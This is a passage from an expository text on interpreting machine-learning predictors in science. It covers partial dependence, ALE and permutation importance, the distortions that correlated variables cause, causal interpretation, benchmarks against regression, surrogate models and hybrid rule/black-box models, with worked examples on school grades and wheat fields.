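where x is how far a pupil's Portuguese grade lies above the average of 12.55, on a scale from 0 to 20. The 10.46 is the predicted mathematics grade of a pupil with average Portuguese, and 0.77 is the slope.

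Their three-layer network has no such elements. Some researchers look for units that each respond to one recognisable thing, but Freiesleben and colleagues point to a unit in an image classifier that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. Changing a unit that seems to stand for a concept also tends not to change the predictions in the way the concept would suggest. Gambhir and colleagues, writing about physics, start from the opposite axiom, that machine-learned models differ from classical ones only in size. The two views are more similar than they sound, because Freiesleben and colleagues also describe a continuum between classical and machine-learned models, and mention the wave function as a hard-to-interpret element of a classical theory.

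The whole function does stand for something, because of how the network learns. Among all functions of X, the one with the smallest expected squared error is the conditional mean

m(x) = E[Y | X = x]

so a network trained to minimise squared error approximates the average mathematics grade of pupils with attributes x. That average is a fact about pupils. If a researcher could calculate some quantity from m and the distribution of X, the same calculation applied to the fitted function f̂ estimates it. Such a calculation is a property descriptor, and Freiesleben and colleagues require it to be continuous, so that a small error in f̂ causes only a small error in the answer.

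They distinguish this use from an audit. An auditor checking a lending model for discrimination may have good reason to look at its output for an applicant who could not exist. There is no good reason to do so when the goal is to learn about applicants, because m is undefined for such an applicant and the output does not approximate anything.

### From a question to an estimate: the school grades

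Freiesleben and colleagues work through the school data in five steps:

1. State the question as a formula. How do expected mathematics grades vary with Portuguese grades? Writing P for the Portuguese grade, the target is E[Y | P = p].
2. Check that a perfect predictor would be enough to answer it. The network uses every recorded attribute, so the researcher has to average over the others: E[Y | P = p] = E[m(X) | P = p]. This requires knowing how the other attributes are distributed among pupils with Portuguese grade p.
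3. Replace m by the fitted network f̂, which gives the descriptor.
4. Estimate it from data, here by averaging the network's predictions over the pupils with each grade. Some grades are rare, so they added six copies of the data with the Portuguese grade shifted by one, two or three points up or down, on the grounds that daily form and inconsistent marking make grades noisy anyway.
5. Quantify the uncertainty.

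The resulting curve rises clearly between grades 8 and 17 and much less outside that range, a pattern a straight line cannot show. But the network's lower test error is poor evidence that the bend is real, because the network also had the other attributes. A fair test of curvature would compare the line with a network given only the Portuguese grade.

The curve differs from the truth because of model error, which arises because f̂ differs from m, and estimation error, which arises because the researcher averages over a finite set of pupils. The researcher can measure estimation error by varying the pupils while keeping the network fixed, but measuring model error requires retraining the network on resampled data. In the school example, most of the uncertainty was model error. The confidence band was narrow between 8 and 17 and wide outside that range, so the curve's flat ends may be due to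 chance, since there were few pupils there.

Molnar, Freiesleben and König develop the same idea for two of the summaries defined below, partial dependence and permutation importance, and propose intervals based on refitting the model. These intervals assume that the learning procedure is right on average over training sets, which nobody can test. Regularisation gives reason to doubt this assumption, as in double machine learning.

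Ghidini (2024), in *Statistics and explainability*, also wants researchers to define explanations as statistical quantities, with estimators, convergence results and bootstrap intervals. She would, however, deal with uncertainty about the model first, then attach intervals to the explanation of the model that remains. This makes sense for an audit, but if the aim is to learn about pupils, it would leave out the larger error in the school example.

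The network may not have been needed, since one could estimate E[Y | P = p] by averaging the actual mathematics grades of pupils with Portuguese grade p. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend using a predictor when explanatory variables are cheap to collect and the response is expensive or lies in the future. They advise against it when the researcher can compute the quantity more reliably by other means.

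### Three curves for one variable

From here on X again means all the explanatory variables. Xⱼ is the one of interest and X₋ⱼ the rest.

Partial dependence, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, sets Xⱼ to the same value x for every case, leaves the other variables as they are, and averages the predictions:

PDⱼ(x) = E[f̂(x, X₋ⱼ)]

Conditional partial dependence, also known as the M plot, averages only over cases that really have that value. The school curve is of this kind:

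Mⱼ(x) = E[f̂(X) | Xⱼ = x]

Accumulated local effects, or ALE, add up small changes. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, defines them, for a smooth f̂, as

ALEⱼ(x) = ∫ E[∂f̂/∂xⱼ | Xⱼ = z] dz − constant

with the integral running from the smallest observed value up to x. In practice the researcher cuts the range of Xⱼ into intervals. Each case in an interval gets two predictions, one with Xⱼ at the upper end and one with Xⱼ at the lower end, and everything else unchanged. The researcher averages the differences within each interval and adds them up from left to right. This takes two predictions per case, where partial dependence takes one per case for every point on the curve.

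Suppose that f̂(x) = x₁ + x₂, and that the two variables are linearly related, with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. Partial dependence and ALE both give x₁ a slope of 1. The conditional curve has a slope of 1.9, because cases with a higher x₁ also tend to have a higher x₂. That slope is right for predicting a case from its x₁ alone, but reading it as the contribution of x₁ when x₂ stays the same is the familiar mistake of leaving a relevant variable out of a regression.

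With interactions, partial dependence and ALE can disagree as well. Apley considers f̂(x) = x₁x₂ for normal variables with correlation ρ. The partial dependence on x₁ is zero everywhere, since x₂ averages zero. The local effect of x₁ is x₂, which averages ρz among cases with x₁ = z. Accumulating these averages and centring the result gives the parabola ρ(x₁² − 1)/2. Apley thinks the debate over which is better is "largely academic", because nobody should interpret the effect of one variable alone when the interaction is this strong. He recommends plotting the two variables together.

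### Scores for importance

Sometimes the question is how much a variable matters, whatever the shape of its effect. The scores in common use measure different things. Let v(S) be the reduction in expected squared error from predicting Y as well as possible with the variables in S, compared with predicting the overall average for everyone. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, define three scores from it:

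- Marginal importance is v({j}), the value of the variable by itself.
- Conditional importance is v(all) − v(all except j), what the variable adds once the others are known. Researchers estimate it by removing the variable and refitting the predictor, a procedure with the name LOCO (leave one covariate out).
- Shapley importance averages the gain from adding the variable over every order in which one could add the variables. With two variables it is ½·v({1}) + ½·[v({1,2}) − v({2})] for the first. SAGE is a method for estimating such scores from one fitted predictor.

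Permutation importance, which Breiman proposed in 2001 for random forests, does not refit anything. The researcher shuffles the column of Xⱼ, so that each case gets the value of some other case, and records how much the error rises:

PIⱼ = E[(Y − f̂(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))²] − E[(Y − f̂(X))²]

where X̃ⱼ is the shuffled value. This is cheap, works for any predictor, and needs no tuning. Breiman also used a forest's importance scores in his reanalysis of hepatitis data.

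The Shapley idea also applies to single predictions. It divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the explanatory variables, again by averaging each variable's contribution over the orders in which the variables could enter. This requires a prediction when only some variables are known. One version fills in the unknown variables with draws from the whole data set, and another with draws from cases that share the known values.

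### What goes wrong when variables move together

Suppose nitrogen and water on wheat fields each come in three levels: low (0), medium (1) and high (2). Farmers who fertilise heavily also irrigate heavily, so the two levels never differ by more than one. The seven possible combinations are equally common. The yield in tonnes is exactly 3 plus the nitrogen level, and water has no effect.

A decision tree can fit this perfectly with some splits on water:

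- On low-water fields it predicts 3 tonnes if nitrogen is low and 4 otherwise.
- On medium-water fields it predicts 3, 4 or 5, according to nitrogen.
- On high-water fields it predicts 5 if nitrogen is high and 4 otherwise.

The tree predicts every existing field correctly. It differs from the formula "3 plus nitrogen" in only two cases. It predicts 4 instead of 3 for low nitrogen with high water, and 4 instead of 5 for high nitrogen with low water. No test set drawn from these farms would show the difference.

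Shuffling the water column raises the tree's error from 0 to 0.16, which makes water look relevant. About 16% of the shuffled cases are combinations that no farm has, and the tree is off by one tonne on each of them. The table gives every score for this example, in squared tonnes.

| Score | What it measures | Nitrogen | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Value of the variable by itself | 0.57 | 0.14 |
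| Conditional (leave out and refit) | Value added to the other variable | 0.43 | 0 |
| Shapley | Value averaged over both orders | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Permutation, correct formula | Reliance of this function on the variable | 1.14 | 0 |
| Permutation, tree | Reliance of this function on the variable | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Conditional permutation, either function | Reliance, within existing combinations | 0.86 | 0 |

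Conditional permutation shuffles water only among fields with the same nitrogen level. Low-nitrogen fields swap low and medium water but never receive high water. The tree and the formula now get the same scores, as they should, because they agree on every field that exists.

The marginal and Shapley scores for water are correctly above zero, because water helps predict yield when the nitrogen level is unknown. Such credit can surprise a reader when it appears in a single prediction. A field with high nitrogen and high water yields 5 tonnes, one above the average. If the attribution fills in unknown variables from fields that share the known values, it gives 0.75 tonnes to nitrogen and 0.25 to water. If it fills them in from all fields, it gives 1 and 0 for the correct formula, but 0.71 and 0.29 for the tree. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*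 (2025) discusses the same choice for SAGE. If the function ignores a variable, drawing from the whole data set gives that variable a score of zero, but drawing only from data that match the known values can still give it credit, as it does for water here.

The curves have the same problem. The tree's partial dependence on water rises from 3.71 to 4.00 to 4.29 tonnes, although water has no effect on yield, and its partial dependence on nitrogen runs from 3.29 to 4.71 instead of from 3 to 5. The conditional curve for water rises even more steeply, from 3.5 to 4.5, but it correctly shows that well-watered fields yield more. ALE needs narrow intervals to avoid this problem. Water has only three levels, so the step from low to medium compares the tree's predictions for high-nitrogen fields at medium and at low water, and the curve rises by 0.33.

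Conditional versions also make a variable look less important when another one resembles it. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) proves that for a linear regression the expected permutation score of a variable is 2β²Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², where β is its coefficient. The conditional score replaces the deviations from the average with the residuals from predicting the variable from the others. If the variable has a correlation of 0.9 with one other variable, its conditional score is 19% of the original. Suppose Y = X₁ + X₂, where both variables have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Leaving out either variable and refitting raises the mean squared error by 0.19, while leaving out both raises it by 3.8. Someone who read only the separate scores might drop both. Hooker and Mentch therefore advise removing variables that look suspiciously similar as a group and refitting.

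Drawing a variable conditionally on the others requires a model of how the variables depend on one another. *Conditional permutation importance* predicts Xⱼ from the other variables, shuffles the residuals among the cases, and adds them back to the predictions. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) analyses this procedure, which assumes that the residuals have roughly the same spread everywhere. Double machine learning uses the same residuals for its variable of interest, and both methods have trouble when the residuals are tiny. *xplainfi* (2026) describes an R package that offers other ways of sampling, based on normal distributions, trees or forests. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes further methods that reduce or eliminate extrapolation, including a restricted design for ALE plots.

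### How well the summaries recover a known relationship

The tree above was built by hand, but trees fitted with ordinary software can behave the same way. Apley drew 200 cases with two strongly correlated variables and set Y = X₁ + X₂² without noise. He fitted a tree with about 100 end groups, a number chosen by cross-validation. Its partial dependence curves were badly wrong at low values, too high for X₁ and too low for X₂. The conditional curves for the two variables looked almost alike because each mixed both effects. The ALE curves came close to the true straight line for X₁ and parabola for X₂.

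He then added noise and fitted neural networks to 50 new data sets. Their cross-validated R² was between 0.965 and 0.975, and the best any model could reach was about 0.972. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time, but many of the partial dependence curves were useless even though the networks predicted almost perfectly. This happened because partial dependence uses the network in regions where cross-validation never tests it.

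Hooker and Mentch used ten variables with known linear coefficients and made the first two strongly correlated (0.9). The first five variables had a coefficient of 1. With 2,000 observations, permutation importance for both a random forest and a neural network ranked the correlated pair above the other three variables with a coefficient of 1, and often above a variable with a coefficient of 1.2. Linear regression kept the right order. More data removed the distortion when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

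Forests and networks make different kinds of errors when predicting for combinations of values that don't exist in the data. In a simpler simulation, where Y depended on x₁ alone, each tree based its prediction for such a combination on cases from one end of the data or the other, so the forest's predictions there shifted systematically towards a dependence on x₂. The networks' predictions instead varied widely from one fit to the next, so refitting and averaging would help more with a network than with a forest. As an alternative to permutation, Hooker and Mentch also suggest using a surrogate model, in this case an additive model fitted to the predictor's outputs.

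Newer simulations separate the sources of error. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, express the expected squared error of a partial dependence or ALE curve as the sum of a squared bias, the variance from refitting the predictor, and the variance from averaging over a finite sample. For partial dependence, the averaging variance shrinks like 1/n, and it is zero for a centred curve if the fitted function has no interactions with the plotted variable. For ALE, it depends on the number of cases in each interval, so scarce data affect ALE more.

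One of their designs has a true function of x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂ and a correlation of 0.9 between x₁ and x₂. They used 80% of the data for fitting and the rest for estimating the curves, and compared each curve with its own true counterpart. With well-tuned boosted trees, the mean squared error of the partial dependence curve for x₁ was 0.30 with 1,250 observations and 0.18 with 10,000, while the error of the ALE curve fell from 0.047 to 0.005. Most of the partial dependence error was bias, and eight times as much data reduced the bias only a little. A tuned model made of smooth curves and pairwise interactions had partial dependence errors of only 0.009 and 0.002 at those sample sizes. It could extrapolate correctly because models of this form can represent the true function exactly, which a researcher with real data can't count on.

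Heiß and colleagues also examined whether to compute the curves on the training data, which researchers have long disagreed about. Doing so introduced no noticeable bias, even for predictors that overfitted, and let them use more cases. Cross-validation, which averages the curves of five predictors each fitted on four fifths of the data, did best when predictors overfitted. For overfitted boosted trees on another test function, it cut the variance of one partial dependence curve from 0.112 with a single held-out sample to 0.046. Their simulations used at most seven variables and two kinds of predictor, so the results provide little evidence about data with hundreds of columns.

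*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) shows that the error in a leave-one-out or SAGE importance score comes mainly from excess risk, which is how much worse the fitted predictor does than the best possible one with the same variables. The error depends on the difference in excess risk between the predictors with and without the variable. If the full predictor falls short of its optimum by 0.10 and the reduced one by only 0.02, the score comes out 0.08 too low, and a useful variable may seem unimportant. The paper therefore recommends averaging several predictors first and then computing importance scores for the averaged predictor.

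Yasenov and Adams-Cohen ran the broadest comparison, with 48 designs and 50 data sets per design. They varied the sample size (200 or 1,000), the number of variables (10 or 50), the correlation within pairs of variables (0, 0.5 or 0.9) and the form of the relationship. They compared boosted trees and a regularised linear regression with two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2. These foundation models are neural networks trained in advance on many tables. They take the researcher's data as input and predict new cases without further fitting.

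With the leave-one-out score, the foundation models and boosted trees picked 94–99% of the variables correctly when the true relationship was linear or had thresholds, and 79–83% when it consisted only of products of variables. Linear regression picked 37% correctly for products and 52% for other nonlinear relationships, so a flexible predictor is clearly worth using here. However, these percentages overstate how well all the methods would do in practice, because the simulation gave each method the number of variables to pick, which a researcher would not know.

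The foundation models predicted better than the boosted trees on average for every form of relationship. They also did better at measuring the value of a variable by itself, although some of that gap may arise because the boosted trees reused tuning settings suited to the full set of variables. The two kinds of predictor were about equal on Shapley scores. In one of the hardest designs, with products of variables, 50 variables, 1,000 observations and a correlation of 0.9, the two foundation models picked 67% and 57% of the variables correctly with the leave-one-out score, against 75% for the boosted trees. So choosing the predictor with the lowest test error is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee the best account of which variables matter.

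The product relationships also show that the choice of score can completely hide a relationship. If Y is the product of two independent variables that average zero, neither helps to predict Y by itself, so both have a marginal importance of zero. A researcher who screened variables one at a time would discard both, even though together they determine Y.

### When a curve can have a causal meaning

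Everything so far concerns associations. Partial dependence has a special status because its formula matches a standard one in causal inference. Write Y(x) for the yield a field would have if someone set its nitrogen to x. If the other variables in the model are enough to remove confounding, then

E[Y(x)] = E[ E[Y | Xⱼ = x, X₋ⱼ] ]

The right-hand side is the partial dependence of a perfect predictor. Freiesleben and colleagues credit this observation to Qingyuan Zhao and Trevor Hastie. They stress that the measured variables must account for the common causes of nitrogen and yield, as in double machine learning, and that f̂ must be close to the conditional mean.

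The data must also contain fields with every relevant combination of nitrogen and the other variables. Correlation between variables can leave some combinations missing. Partial dependence estimates what would happen if every field got high nitrogen, including those with little water, but no field on the farms above has both. The tree and the formula give different answers for that combination, and the data can't show which is right. The conditional curve avoids the missing combinations but includes the effects of variables correlated with nitrogen. Under the same no-confounding condition, ALE needs only fields with similar nitrogen levels and otherwise similar conditions. It then describes the effect of small changes in nitrogen among fields already near a given level, which may be all that observational data can support.

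Partial dependence can also miss part of a cause's effect when the predictor uses a variable that the cause changes. Suppose that 10 kg of nitrogen adds 0.05 tonnes of grain directly and also makes the crop 1 cm taller by midsummer, and that each extra centimetre adds 0.10 tonnes. The total effect is 0.15 tonnes. If the predictor uses midsummer height, partial dependence holds height fixed and shows a gain of only 0.05 tonnes. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show natural direct effects, meaning the effects when all other variables keep the values they had before the intervention. To get the total effect, the researcher needs a causal model of how nitrogen changes height, and must give the predictor both the new nitrogen values and the resulting heights.

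Even then, the plot describes an effect on the predictor's output. If a network predicts wheat yield from the farm's profit, entering a higher profit will raise the prediction without changing the actual yield.

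## Benchmark comparisons: what flexibility gains and what simple partners cost

Researchers can check whether a method recovers the true relationship in a simulation, because they know what it is. They can't do this with real data, but they can measure test error. Comparing test errors over many data sets shows how often a flexible predictor captures a pattern that a regression misses. It also shows how much accuracy researchers lose by having a simple model make part of the prediction.

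### How often a flexible predictor beats regression

Many of these comparisons concern yes/no responses, for which the usual interpretable model is logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + …

Here p is the probability of a yes. One more unit of X₁ multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by e^β₁, whatever the values of the other variables. A common measure of accuracy is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model ranks a random yes case above a random no case. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

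Levy and O'Malley (2020), in *Don't dismiss logistic regression*, compared logistic regression with random forests on 556 data sets from OpenML, a public repository, using five-fold cross-validation. The average AUROC was 0.87 for the forests and 0.81 for the regressions. The gap was slightly larger, 0.86 against 0.78, on the 277 data sets with 5 to 110 variables and 50 to 2,500 cases, where researchers would normally use a regression.

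These regressions had no squared terms or interactions, so the comparison shows what a forest gains over a regression in its simplest form. Levy and O'Malley also acknowledge that a repository built for machine learning may favour those methods. They cite a 2019 review of clinical prediction models that found no benefit from machine learning over logistic regression.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) was much stricter about which data sets it included. It kept 51 of 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks, rejecting duplicates, tiny data sets, images converted into tables and tasks that nobody would face in practice. It rated the models with the Elo system from chess, where a lead of 400 points means expected odds of 10 to 1 in a head-to-head comparison. The table shows some of the results. For "tuned" models, settings were chosen by cross-validation and the predictions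 of several versions of the model were averaged.

| Model | Elo rating | How far the best method's error was below this model's, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked neural network, tuned | 1569 | 6.4% |
| Boosted trees (LightGBM), tuned | 1532 | 8.3% |
| Explainable boosting machine, tuned | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest, tuned | 1201 | 14.9% |
| Random forest, default settings | 1000 | 21.0% |
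| Linear or logistic regression, tuned | 919 | 30.6% |

The ratings imply that the top-ranked network would beat the tuned regression on about 98% of data sets, but that a forest with default settings would beat the regression on only about 61%. How often a flexible model wins therefore depends heavily on how well the analyst uses it.

The explainable boosting machine is an interpretable model that adds up one learned curve per variable and some terms for pairs of variables, and the analyst can plot every term. It roughly matched the tuned forest, and its gap to the best method was about half the regression's. Much of the regression's shortfall therefore probably came from missing curved effects of single variables and simple interactions. Erickson and colleagues did no feature engineering, so the regressions had no hand-made extra terms.

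Averages hide large differences between data sets. *XNNTab* (2025) reports macro F1, a classification score that counts rare and common classes equally and has a maximum of 1, for seven data sets. Logistic regression came within 0.04 of boosted trees on three of them, but trailed by 0.15 on a fourth and by 0.41 to 0.62 on the other three. A single decision tree did far better than the regression on those last three, so a simple model need not fall that far behind.

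The choice of simple model therefore matters too. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real data sets. For numerical responses, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression (an automated search for a short formula) usually performed best, and features of the data set helped to predict which method would do well. For yes/no responses, they found no stable ranking. They did not include black boxes, so their comparison cannot show how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model.

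*Beyond IID* (2026) compares 11 models on 142 data sets, including data ordered in time and data in groups, such as several records from one patient. Tabular foundation models, the newest flexible predictors, did well with up to 100,000 training rows, but tuned traditional methods beat them on larger data sets and on grouped data. Much scientific data is grouped, so a researcher who wants a benchmark for a regression should try more than one kind of predictor.

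### Adding the predictor's interactions to the regression

If a forest beats a regression because it has picked up interactions, a researcher can try moving those interactions into the regression. The idea is not new: *Risk estimation using probability machines* had already proposed scanning for interactions with learning machines. Levy and O'Malley automated it as follows:

1. Fit a random forest to the training data.
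2. Use SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the variables by the Shapley idea, to calculate how much each pair of variables contributes jointly, beyond what the two contribute separately.
3. Add up the size of these joint contributions over all cases and rank the pairs.
4. Add the products of the top pairs to the logistic regression as new terms, refit it, and measure its accuracy on held-out data.

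They did this for the 277 smaller data sets. The gain was larger where the forest had a larger lead, but it was modest. The fitted line was

gain from the added terms = −0.01 + 0.26 × (forest's lead over the plain regression)

with both quantities in AUROC. At the average lead of 0.077 the line gives a gain of about 0.01, so the added interactions closed only a small part of the gap. The extended regression beat the forest on 61 of the 277 data sets, or 22%. This is not the share of data sets on which the interactions helped, because plain regression may already have been ahead of the forest on some of the 61.

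Levy and O'Malley also point to 37 data sets on which the plain regression performed worse than the forest but the extended regression performed about as well. However, they picked these data sets because the added terms had done unusually well on them. The test for a remaining difference between the extended regression and the forest gave p = 0.07, which is weak evidence that the two perform equally well.

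The gains are small partly because a product of two variables can't represent a bend or threshold in a single variable. In one of Levy and O'Malley's simulations, X is spread evenly from −10 to 10, and the response is yes when X is roughly between −6 and −2.5 or between 0 and 1.5. Logistic regression was right 74.8% of the time, no better than always answering no, while the forest was right 94.8% of the time. Interactions couldn't help because there is only one variable. Levy and O'Malley suggest adding transformed single variables as a next step.

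In data on epistasis, where the effect of one gene depends on another, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.47, which is no better than guessing, while the forest reached 0.80. Four interactions stood out in the SHAP ranking, and the regression with added interactions reached 0.85. In data on diabetes among the Pima people, the regression and the forest both had an AUROC of 0.83, and adding interactions to the regression made no difference. SHAP still ranked one interaction first, between body mass index and a plasma measurement, but some interaction always ranks first, so a top rank is not evidence that the interaction exists.

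A lasso that searches all pairwise products can also find candidates. It did about as well as the forest-based method across the 277 data sets, although in the epistasis data it reached only 0.77 and dropped every single-gene term. There are only 190 pairs to search with 20 variables but almost 500,000 with 1,000, so the forest should be most useful when there are many variables. However, a tree usually splits on a variable only if that split helps by itself, so a forest can miss two variables that matter only in combination.

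Anyone who wants to publish such an interaction should test it on data that weren't used to choose it. Using the same data for both makes the p-value too small.

### When a flexible predictor has nothing to add

In *Constructing Effective Machine Learning Models for the Sciences*, Allen and Tkatchenko (2022) explain why a flexible predictor sometimes can't improve on a regression with a few added terms. The obvious reason is that the relationship is additive and linear, or that the researcher already knows the right transformation. For example, a country's average happiness rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of income per head.

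A second reason applies to variables with only two values. Two such variables have four combinations, and the equation

Y = a + bX₁ + cX₂ + dX₁X₂ + ε

has four coefficients, so it can fit any four averages exactly. There are no bends for a neural network to discover. Only interactions among more variables remain, and data quickly become scarce for these. If four variables each have ten equally common values, a given combination of two values occurs in 1% of cases, and a given combination of all four in 0.01%. A sample of 10,000 then contains about one case of each four-way combination.

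The other reasons have to do with the data rather than the relationship. Allen and Tkatchenko simulated a response with a curve and an interaction:

y = β₀x₀ + β₁x₁ + αx₀x₁ + γx₀² + ε

One benchmark compared a linear regression on x₀ and x₁ alone with kernel ridge regression, a flexible method. The flexible method's advantage grew with the strength α of the interaction, but appeared only when the sample was large enough. It shrank when a continuous variable was sorted into a few bins or had more missing values. A survey that asks people to tick one of five weight ranges, for example, loses any differences within each range. A bend in a relationship can also be hard to detect if the data are noisy or the bend affects few cases. If a child's IQ predicts later test scores along a straight line except among the top and bottom 2.5% of children, a flexible model will hardly reduce the average error.

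Even where the relationship is clearly nonlinear, the best model can be interpretable. Allen and Tkatchenko cite a one-line formula, found by an automated search, that predicts whether a material forms a perovskite crystal, mostly from the sizes of its ions. It was right for 92% of 576 materials.

### What a tie tells a scientist

If a regression and several well-tuned predictors have the same test error with the same variables, the simple form may be adequate for predicting the response from these variables in the range that the data cover. Allen and Tkatchenko's list also suggests other explanations. The measurements may be too crude to reveal a curved relationship, or the sample may be too small, since a tie at 300 cases can disappear at 30,000.

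The choice of accuracy measure also affects these comparisons, because AUROC depends only on how a model ranks the cases. With one explanatory variable, any two curves that rise throughout rank the cases identically, so a straight line and a curve that flattens sharply would have the same AUROC, even if one of them gave badly wrong probabilities.

Most importantly, a tie in test error doesn't show that the coefficients are right. Unmeasured confounding, such as farmers putting more fertiliser on better soil, affects the regression and the forest alike, so their test errors can still be equal. Correlated variables cause a different problem. Let Y = X₁ + X₂ + ε, where X₁ and X₂ have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and ε has variance 4. The true equation has an R² of 0.49. The equation Y = 2X₁, which leaves out X₂, has an R² of 0.46. In a small sample the two would be hard to tell apart,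 although X₂ has the same effect as X₁ in the first and no effect in the second.

When the black-box predictor clearly outperforms the regression, we learn that the regression's form is wrong somewhere, but not where or whether the error affects the coefficient of interest. Finding that out requires looking inside the predictor or fitting a simpler model to its predictions.

### Surrogate models

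To fit a surrogate model to a black box, the researcher chooses inputs x₁, …, xₙ, records the outputs f̂(xᵢ), and finds the simple function g that minimises

Σ (f̂(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))²

The function g might be a short tree or a linear equation. A global surrogate approximates the predictor everywhere, while a local surrogate, such as LIME, approximates it only near one case to explain a single prediction.

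Fidelity measures how closely the surrogate g matches the predictor it imitates, usually as an R² with the predictor's outputs in place of the responses. It doesn't directly measure how well g describes the world, so the researcher also has to compare g with actual responses in new data. A surrogate can match a bad predictor perfectly, and it can be closer to the truth than the predictor if the part it fails to copy is mostly overfitting.

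With unlimited data from the real input distribution, a linear surrogate of a perfect predictor has exactly the coefficients of an ordinary regression of Y on X. This is because least-squares coefficients depend on the responses only through their average and the averages of products such as X₁Y, and these averages stay the same when Y is replaced by its conditional mean m(X), which is what a perfect predictor returns. The surrogate is then a property descriptor, but the researcher could have computed it without the black box. The black box also adds nothing if it has memorised the training data, because a surrogate fitted to its outputs on those data is identical to a regression on the data.

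The black box can help in between, by smoothing out noise for unstable models such as trees, or by supplying predicted responses for cases that have none. But new inputs bring back the problem of combinations that don't exist. Take the decision tree from the example of nitrogen and water, which predicts every existing wheat field correctly although it uses water, which has no effect. A linear surrogate fitted on the seven combinations that occur gives

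yield = 3 + 1 × nitrogen + 0 × water

which is the truth. Fitted on all nine conceivable combinations, it gives

yield = 3 + 0.67 × nitrogen + 0.33 × water

The second surrogate has a fidelity of 0.83 on its nine inputs, but it assigns water half as much influence as nitrogen.

### Rudin's objection

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2018 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of relying on explanations of black boxes. She also disputes that interpretable models are usually less accurate. Wang and Lin (2021), in *Hybrid Predictive Models*, summarise the central problem with such explanations, which is that an explainer only approximates the black box, so its account of a decision may be wrong. They add that different explainers, or the same one with different settings, can give different explanations of the same prediction.

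The evidence is mixed on whether simpler models are less accurate. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque ensembles predicted only slightly better than interpretable models. It also cites research on real policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Billa and colleagues cite a study of additive models by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a general trade-off. Wang and Lin reply that interpretable models more often do worse on complicated tasks, especially when users will accept only a few rules. The *TabArena* results partly support both positions, because the explainable boosting machine roughly matched tuned forests but trailed the best boosted trees and networks.

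The objection is weaker for a scientist than for a bank or a court. Someone refused a loan is entitled to the actual reason, and an approximate one may be false in their case. A scientist studying how fertiliser relates to yield is not especially interested in why the forest made a particular prediction, and can test the surrogate on new fields. If the surrogate predicts as well as the forest, it can replace the forest, as Rudin recommends. If it predicts worse, the difference in test error shows how much of the predictable variation it misses.

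### Hybrid models: rules for some cases, a black box for the rest

In Wang and Lin's hybrid model, an interpretable model predicts the cases it can handle and passes the rest to a black box. The interpretable model's rule is the actual reason for each prediction it makes, and the method produces no separate explanations.

One version uses two sets of rules. A case that satisfies any rule in the first set gets a yes, a case that satisfies only rules in the second gets a no, and a case that satisfies none goes to the black box. The training algorithm searches for the rules R that minimise

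error rate + α₁ × (number of conditions in the rules) − α₂ × (share of cases the rules decide)

The researcher sets α₁, the penalty for each condition in the rules, and α₂, the reward for covering more cases with them. With 10,000 cases, α₁ = 0.001 and α₂ = 0.05, an additional condition must be offset by 10 fewer errors or an equivalent gain in coverage. Covering 100 more cases offsets up to 5 additional errors. Wang and Lin define a model's transparency as the share of cases that the rules decide.

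The other version uses a weighted sum of the variables and two thresholds. It predicts yes above the upper threshold and no below the lower one, and sends cases in between to the black box. Its objective replaces the coverage term with a penalty on the gap between the thresholds. Both versions need only the black box's predictions on the training data, so they work with a proprietary model.

Wang and Lin tested the method with three black boxes (random forests and two kinds of boosted trees) on four public data sets. The first two numeric columns give test accuracy.

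| Predicted response | Best black box | Best small tree or rule list | As the simple model takes more cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 86.2% | 85.0% | Almost no loss up to about half of the cases |
| Outcome in a survey of young people exposed to violence | 90.4% | 88.6% | Slight gain up to about 80%, then a rapid drop |
| Acceptance of a shopping coupon | 77.4% | 67.8% | Steady loss |
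| Frisking during a police stop | 70.2% | 67.9% | Steady loss |

In the income data, two rules decided 71.6% of the cases, and the whole hybrid was right 85.0% of the time, against 85.6% for its black box alone. Both rules predict a low income. One applies to people under 42 with no capital gains who work less than 40 hours a week and are not married, and the other to people with limited education and no capital gains or losses. The rules thus decided the easy cases and left the black box those where income is harder to explain. That may be a good division of labour for a decision-maker, but someone studying income can't take 71.6% coverage to mean that the model explains 71.6% of the relationship.

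On the survey of young people, lasso regression was more accurate than every black box, at 90.9%. However, it used 303 coefficients, which Wang and Lin consider too many for the model to be interpretable.

Their most detailed application uses 12,907 patients, of whom 8.5% developed cardiovascular disease within ten years. Five rules with a total of 19 conditions made the predictions for 51% of the patients. One rule assigns a risk of 2% to people who eat dark bread, have never smoked, and have low blood pressure and low triglycerides. The algorithm chose these conditions only for their joint accuracy, so the rule doesn't show that dark bread protects the heart. A lasso regression with 19 coefficients, which covers every patient, had a higher AUROC than some of the hybrids whose rules covered fewer than half. The black box is worth keeping only if it makes the hybrid more accurate than a fully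 interpretable model of acceptable size can be.

*Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) compares methods that use an interpretable model for some cases and pass the rest to a black box, often a forest of 100 trees.

### Local linear models trained with help from a black box

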